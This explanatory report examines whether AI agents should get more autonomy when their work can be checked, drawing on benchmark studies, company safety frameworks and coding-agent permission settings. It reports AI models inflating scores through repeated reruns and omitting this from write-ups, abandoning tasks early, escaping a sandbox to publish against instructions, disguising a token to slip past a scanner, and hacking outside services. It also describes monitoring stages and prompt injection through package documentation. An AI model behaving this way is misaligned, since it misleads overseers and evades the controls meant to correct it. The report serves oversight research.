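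*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that, for idealised computers, no gatekeeper can always judge correctly whether a program written by an agent obeys a fixed rule. A gatekeeper can still be safe if it blocks everything it can't clear, as Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock does.

The wording of a rule about means therefore greatly affects how well it can be checked. A program can enforce a list of permitted systems, provided that none of them gives access to systems outside the list. But a rule such as "Do no harm to third parties" requires a reviewer to judge each action, and an agent can look for actions that the reviewer will misjudge.

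### What an agent should do when a task is impossible

In ExploitGym, an agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible gets the same score as one that fails. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that the assigned flaw was not exploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of Opus 4.7's decisions to stop were probably right, but there is no way to tell from the score how many.

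Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a reward for reporting that a task can't be solved. To stop agents from reporting every hard task, the developer checks some reports and pays nothing for any it finds false. To extend the earlier example, suppose that an honest solution earns 100 points and takes effort worth 20, a report earns 80, and the developer checks half the reports. The audit rate is 50%, and a detected cheat again loses only its 100 points.

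| Chance that the task is impossible, as the agent sees it | Honest attempt pays | Report pays | Concealed cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 75 |

An agent that knows which tasks are impossible reports them and solves the rest. An agent that is unsure still scores highest by cheating and concealing it. If the penalty for cheating rises from 100 to 300 points, concealed cheating earns only 45 points, and the unsure agent reports the task instead. Credit for stopping and penalties for cheating therefore work better together than either does alone.

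Hochberg assumes that the developer checks reports without error. That would be difficult on ExploitGym, since nobody has a solution to every task. A developer could mix in tasks with known solutions and withhold the credit when an agent reports one of those as impossible. This would discourage false reports without requiring anyone to prove that the remaining tasks can't be done. The developer can also remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the flaw that allows it. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward never favours concealment, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

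An agent also needs somewhere to send its report. OpenAI's agents did not see an easy way to reach a person, and nobody read the complaints from DeepMind's agents until the run ended. An "impossible" button that messages the staff in charge would give an agent an alternative to searching for another way in. If many agents pressed it on the same tasks, the staff would also learn that the benchmark was faulty. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

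Agents that have already broken a rule are harder to deal with. If they expect to lose everything, as many of OpenAI's agents did, they have no reason to stop. If they expect leniency for confessing, the first violation becomes less risky. Gans and Holden find that a separate penalty for continuing can solve both problems, as long as the penalty can be made large enough and continuing without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for the agent.

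## Research tasks that no program can grade

For much research, nobody knows how to write a program that can usefully grade the results. If an agent claims to have found a better way to train language models, a program can rerun the agent's code and confirm the reported numbers. But it can't easily determine whether the method is an old one under a new name, whether the comparison with earlier methods was fair, or whether the improvement matters. If agents may work alone only on checkable goals, they should not do this kind of research without supervision.

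### Experts as checkers

Scientists mostly rely on peer review to judge research that no program can grade, but peer review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

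Anyone who can produce many papers with little effort can exploit reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers accept a worthless paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and doesn't have to mention the rejections. An accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an AI system does good research.

Two studies from 2026 used a more demanding standard by giving agents problems that human researchers had recently worked on but whose solutions the agents had not seen.

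### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers devised in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

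This task had a numerical score, the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved. Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. In the longer report of the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement.

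Both agents implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. For example, if scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them, much like the coding agents that reported unfinished work as complete.

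A stricter scorer could have prevented the inflation by fixing the training time and rerunning each submitted method several times, but it could not have measured novelty. Epoch AI's researchers learned from the models' reasoning that both methods drew on existing work, which was barely acknowledged in the write-ups. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training, and did not mention where the idea came from. A high score therefore would not have shown that an agent had invented anything, although a low score was enough to show that it had not matched the human method.

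### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used human reviewers instead of a score to evaluate agents' research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, then asked the papers' authors to review the results as they would any submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and full access to the web. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

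The team surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but both authors rejected the papers.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
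| Question | Can researchers measure and control a language model's personality by changing its parameters? | Can the internal workings of a model that makes predictions from tables reveal when its accuracy has dropped on new data? |
| What the agent did | Trained models towards traits such as cheerfulness, and measured them largely by counting typical words | Tried several internal signals without success, concluded that none could work, and proposed a general-purpose alarm |
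| Main objections | The traits looked hand-picked, the data were thin and the measure was potentially circular | A few failures do not prove impossibility, and the proposed alarm repeated earlier work |
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

A program could have confirmed most of the numbers in both papers without detecting these faults. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the agent's count of those words could rise even if the model had learned little about personality. The accuracy alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.60 on real ones, and someone has to know that the real changes are the ones that matter.

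The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing a better one. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present failed experiments as a finding. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, a fault that a program could easily have caught, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

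Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But when they repeated the accuracy-alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the faults reappeared. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact results may be out of date.

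Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents withdrew attractive early claims when the evidence was against them. Sol, which had inflated its score in Epoch AI's test, recorded its hypotheses in advance in this study and reported a negative result. It may have behaved differently because Epoch AI's test gave it a numerical target to inflate. But the tasks and instructions also differed in many other ways, and a handful of runs is too few to show which difference mattered.

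### Could AI reviewers do the grading?

Kirgis and colleagues also gave each agent an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint equal weight. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

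The stricter reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but this is a tiny sample, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. How often the stricter reviewer accepts good work is unknown. An obvious next test would be to run it on the original authors' papers.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and low in novelty and generality. Nobody compared these verdicts with human decisions, so they aren't yet reliable evidence of how good the papers were.

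### An enzyme system found by 950 agents

In some research, a program can check only part of the work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported finding the system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic says its scientists gave them only high-level direction.

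In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe agents that searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, The Express Tribune reports in *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). In one family, the gene for the enzyme sits near a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

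Anyone with the database can confirm that these sequences exist and repeat. Yoon and colleagues also found that the repeats are highly active when such a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. But nobody yet knew what the system did, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Its importance was therefore still a matter of judgement.

Credit for the discovery was also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude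 on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Checking the DNA can't show who noticed the repeats first, because the sequences would be the same either way. Yoon and colleagues have transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the sequence directly, and these are good evidence about that step. But they can't show whether the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats earlier. Establishing that would require the team's unpublished records.

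### Work that someone will read anyway

The enzyme's importance was hard to judge, but that was no reason to supervise every step of the search. The agents were drawing up a list of candidates from data, and a worthless candidate would mainly have wasted the time of the biologists who followed it up. The same is true of much everyday work. For example, no program can grade a speech, but the speaker will read the draft before giving the speech and can throw out a bad one.

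Whether such delegation is worthwhile depends largely on how long the reading takes. Suppose a usable draft saves four hours of writing and a person needs half an hour to judge each draft. Ignoring the agent's running costs, delegation is worthwhile if more than one draft in eight is usable. If the drafts are misleading and each takes three hours to check, more than three in four must be usable. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's study fooled nobody, but they still matter because its researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up much of the time an automated researcher would save.

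The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is good evidence that long, unsupervised work on an uncheckable goal can be harmless. Their agents worked for days, produced two bad papers, cost the team some money and took up reviewers' time. Nobody relied on the conclusions, because experts read the papers first. Requiring a checkable goal before an agent may work alone would have ruled out this experiment for no clear benefit.

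The argument has limits, because reading a draft doesn't undo what an agent did while writing it. One of these agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project's files. Rejecting the paper would not have made the token safe again. The reader must also be able to recognise bad work. A patient who asks an agent for a treatment plan will read it carefully, but may not notice a dangerous dose.

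### The pull towards work that a program can score

If organisations give agents freedom only on tasks that a program can grade, research effort may shift towards questions whose answers can be scored. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglected the unmeasured part of his job for a similar reason. Kirgis and colleagues observe that most recent work on automating AI research already uses tasks with a fixed, narrow measure of success.

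Researchers often choose tasks that a program can grade, and they do so openly and for sensible reasons. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tests whether models can speed up the training of a small image classifier, partly because the task is "very well defined", but acknowledges that this is far from the real goal of building a next-generation model. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 tasks in AI research, each scored by how much of the gap between a starting solution and a perfect score the agent closes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closes 29.7% of the gap on average. They compared 13 models, which would have been much harder without such scores.

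The choice of task has more serious consequences in safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, acknowledge that progress in aligning AI is hard to measure, so they had agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these failures substantially and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, so the gains did not come only from fitting the score. But these agents would not help with a failure that has no benchmark, however dangerous it was.

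If half the time on a research project goes into work that a program can score, and agents make that half ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before. The work that no program can score then grows from half of the project's time to about 91%. A laboratory can respond by putting more people on that work, or by choosing projects that have less of it. The second option produces more results, but it means the laboratory chooses what to study by how easily the work can be scored.

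None of these examples measures how far human effort has moved. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If agents take over the scorable work and leave people more time for those judgements, work on the unscored questions could even benefit.

The enzyme search shows what a narrower goal can miss. Yoon and colleagues point out that conventional search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they overlook other anomalies. Anthropic could have scored its agents on how many matches to known features they found, and a program could have checked that goal completely. But an agent pursuing it would have had little reason to examine an unfamiliar row of repeats.

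## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide what agents may do alone

None of these three companies has a formal rule that lets an agent work alone because a machine can check its results. Their rules for models depend mainly on how much harm a model could do, and their rules for individual actions mainly on what the action could affect. People who use coding agents seem to come closer to matching autonomy to checkability, partly because they can test code.

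### Rules for whole models

Each company publishes a framework for preventing catastrophes such as a large-scale cyberattack. The company names dangerous capabilities, tests new models for them, and prepares safeguards for any model that has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview from 2025, lists nine elements that recur in such policies. These include testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities, and halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. None of the nine concerns how well anyone can check a model's work.

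OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest triggers for safeguards. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had tightened its rules that month, so this doubt was enough to trigger them. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit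 them without a person guiding each step.

Under those rules, OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools. An Astra agent proving a theorem in Lean therefore gets the same monitoring as one drafting a business strategy, even though a machine can check the proof but not the strategy.

OpenAI's framework applies a kind of checkability to the dangers a model poses rather than to its goals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI formally tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without help, is only a "research category" and has no threshold. The framework can therefore restrict a model because of its hacking ability, but not solely because it can work alone for long periods.

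OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the risk that a misaligned model causes harm inside OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomes this but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which connects the company's practices to Californian and EU law, covers models in internal use only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

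Anthropic's policy used to resemble OpenAI's more closely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) replaced this version in February. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for risk reports and their external review. In the reports, Anthropic weighs a model's capabilities against the safeguards in place, so the policy now relies more on an overall judgement of risk and less on a fixed threshold.

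Anthropic says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where "proportional" means proportional to risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon would face restrictions even if a machine could check all of the model's output.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also starts from capabilities. Its "critical capability levels" cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that could undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google reviews the safety argument before releasing the model, and for some levels also before using it widely inside the company. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a research paper from Google DeepMind, gives verifiability a central role, but it is not company policy.

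### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's strictest new rules followed incidents, some of which involved goals that a program could check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In one evaluation, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then made the submission.

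The model had found a better way to lower the learning rate during training, and six later record-setting entries cited its submission. A check on the number of training steps would rightly have passed the work, but it couldn't have shown that the model had broken out of its sandbox to publish it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was not enough.

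OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the work and ask the user to check it. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the severity rating depended partly on luck.

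OpenAI then restored limited access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pause but complains that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. OpenAI's next pause went somewhat further, affecting training as well as use.

That pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's models had hacked four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for slowing down. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs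 to test its safeguards and look for more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI had previously left some training and evaluation runs with tools unmonitored. It now monitors all of them for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system works in stages:

1. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of the session.
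3. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity.
4. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

An agent could therefore keep running for an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone met these targets. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

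OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the current rules. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also stop any research model through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails.

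A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A rigorous safety case would be harder to make for frontier training than for an aircraft.

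### One coding session under four settings

Rules for single actions are more practical. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent edits a file, runs the tests, installs a software package and deploys the fix to the live site. The table shows how common settings in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI handle each step, according to the companies' documentation from early 2026.

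| Step | Claude Code, manual approval | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, workspace sandbox with approval on request | Gemini CLI, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Asks | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Run the tests | Asks | Goes ahead if an automated check finds it safe | Goes ahead without network access | Asks |
| Install a new package | Asks | Depends on the automated check | Asks for network access | Asks |
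| Deploy to the live site | Asks | Normally blocked unless the developer has authorised it | Asks for network access | Asks |

All three products have a setting that lets users turn off nearly all approval requests. A developer can also approve a particular command, such as the one that runs the tests, for the rest of a session.

Codex's setting mostly contains the agent. It allows whatever stays inside the project folder and asks before doing anything that needs the network. In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model judges how risky an action is. It lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this would become the standard setting on most plans.

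Passing the tests doesn't give the agent permission to deploy under any of these settings. The settings also treat an edit to a thoroughly tested function the same as an edit to an untested one. Many companies do use test results at deployment, where their systems reject any change that fails a test. In those companies, checkability affects whether the code reaches customers, but not what the agent may do alone.

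Anthropic dropped manual approval on the grounds that people approve too much. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. That alone doesn't prove users are careless, since most requests may be harmless. But Anthropic also reports that, in its own tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that, on Anthropic's figures, it would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In the shop example, the instructions could be in the new package's documentation, and the shop's tests would probably not reveal the attack.

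### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how people use this freedom. In Claude Code, the median stretch of unsupervised work lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

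This rise showed no jumps when new models came out, so more capable models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that people came to trust the tool and gave it harder tasks. The product was also improving.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

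Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to let the user choose between approaches. A test suite can rarely settle such a choice, because two designs may pass the same tests and still differ in ways the user cares about. Anthropic can't say whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

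The study also covered customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program), Claude estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It probably overestimated both. The examples of complex tasks were writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws, and a machine can test the results of both. The figures are therefore compatible with granting agents more autonomy when their goals are easier to check, though the study did not measure checkability.

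Risk and reversibility may explain more. Claude rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and most actions were low-risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, whereas moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude could see only individual calls, and some of the riskiest were probably tests.

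Anthropic offers checkability as a partial explanation. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and Anthropic notes that people can test and review code before release, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. It leaves open whether other fields will follow, because checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. A study could examine this explanation more directly by comparing how often the same people approve actions automatically in projects with strong tests and those with weak ones.

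Google DeepMind's experience suggests that tests replace only part of human judgement. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Code is among the easiest kinds of work for a machine to check, but engineers can't use a test to decide which change to make next. Some of the human involvement may also have been habit rather than necessity, because the figure describes only what people did.

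Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not require this. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, which excludes most coding agents. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Checkability is not on that list, although a company could argue that it is part of the context. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed that year, they apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated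 products.

### Which variables the rules use

| Variable | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and 2026 rules | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Permission settings for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Central to the assessment of risk | Main trigger | Main trigger | Hardly used |
| Stakes | Catastrophic harm | Severe harm | Severe harm | Risk of the action, in auto mode |
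| Reversibility | No separate test | Helps decide which dangers to track | No separate test | Considered in auto mode |
| Containment | Protection against theft of the model | Sandboxes, and no live internet in frontier training | Protection against theft of the model | Main test in Codex |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard | Required for training and evaluation with tools | A safeguard against loss of control | Automated check in auto mode |
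| Track record | Can inform risk reports | Incidents led to pauses and new tests | No separate test | Left to the user |
| Checkability of the task | Not used | Not used | Not used | Left to the user |

### The case for leaving checkability out

A harmful goal can be easy to check. A program can confirm in a second that a stolen password works or that an attack has opened a locked system. If agents were given more freedom when their goals were easier to check, a criminal's request could qualify more easily than a request for legal advice. The companies therefore have good reason to base their frameworks on what a model could do and who might use it.

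OpenAI's experience in training also suggests that checkable goals don't justify light supervision. Many reinforcement learning tasks are checkable by design, yet OpenAI found agents breaking rules there to earn rewards. It now applies some of its strictest controls to these training runs. Anthropic likewise kept its theorem-proving agents in sandboxes.

It is also easier in practice to ask what a command could destroy than how well someone could check the whole project. A company has to decide how to protect a model before it knows what millions of users will ask for, and a permission system has to judge commands that could belong to many different goals. For example, deleting a folder may be routine tidying or may destroy someone's only copy, and a later check of the finished program may not reveal which.

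These are strong reasons not to relax containment or monitoring when a goal is checkable, but much weaker reasons to ignore checkability when deciding which results a person should review.

### The case for adding it

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 code changes a day, and its staff have time to review 100. Strong tests cover 900 of the changes, and 0.5% of these are wrong despite passing. The other 100 changes affect code with almost no tests, and 10% of them are wrong. The company can expect 14.5 wrong changes a day, 4.5 in the well-tested code and 10 in the barely tested code. If staff review 100 changes at random and recognise every fault they see, they will catch between one and two on average. If they review the 100 barely tested changes instead, they will catch about 10.

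The reviewers do the same amount of work in both cases, and the agents stay in the same sandboxes under the same monitoring. The company gains by using information that the permission settings in the table leave out. Auto mode and Codex currently let an agent edit an untested payment function in the project folder without asking. A better rule might let the agent write the change but require a person to read it before release. Adding checkability to the rules could therefore reduce an agent's autonomy in some cases.

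Giving agents more autonomy when their goals are easier to check could make human approval more useful. People who approve nearly everything are probably not looking closely at each request. If they saw only the decisions that a machine could not check, they would have fewer to consider and more reason to pay attention. High-stakes decisions would still need separate treatment. Even if tests cover a payment function thoroughly, a company may want a person to approve a change that could charge thousands of customers twice.

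The company would first have to measure how good its tests are, for example by mutation testing. This measurement should include only tests that the agent can't edit, because an agent that can write its own tests could earn more freedom by writing easy ones.
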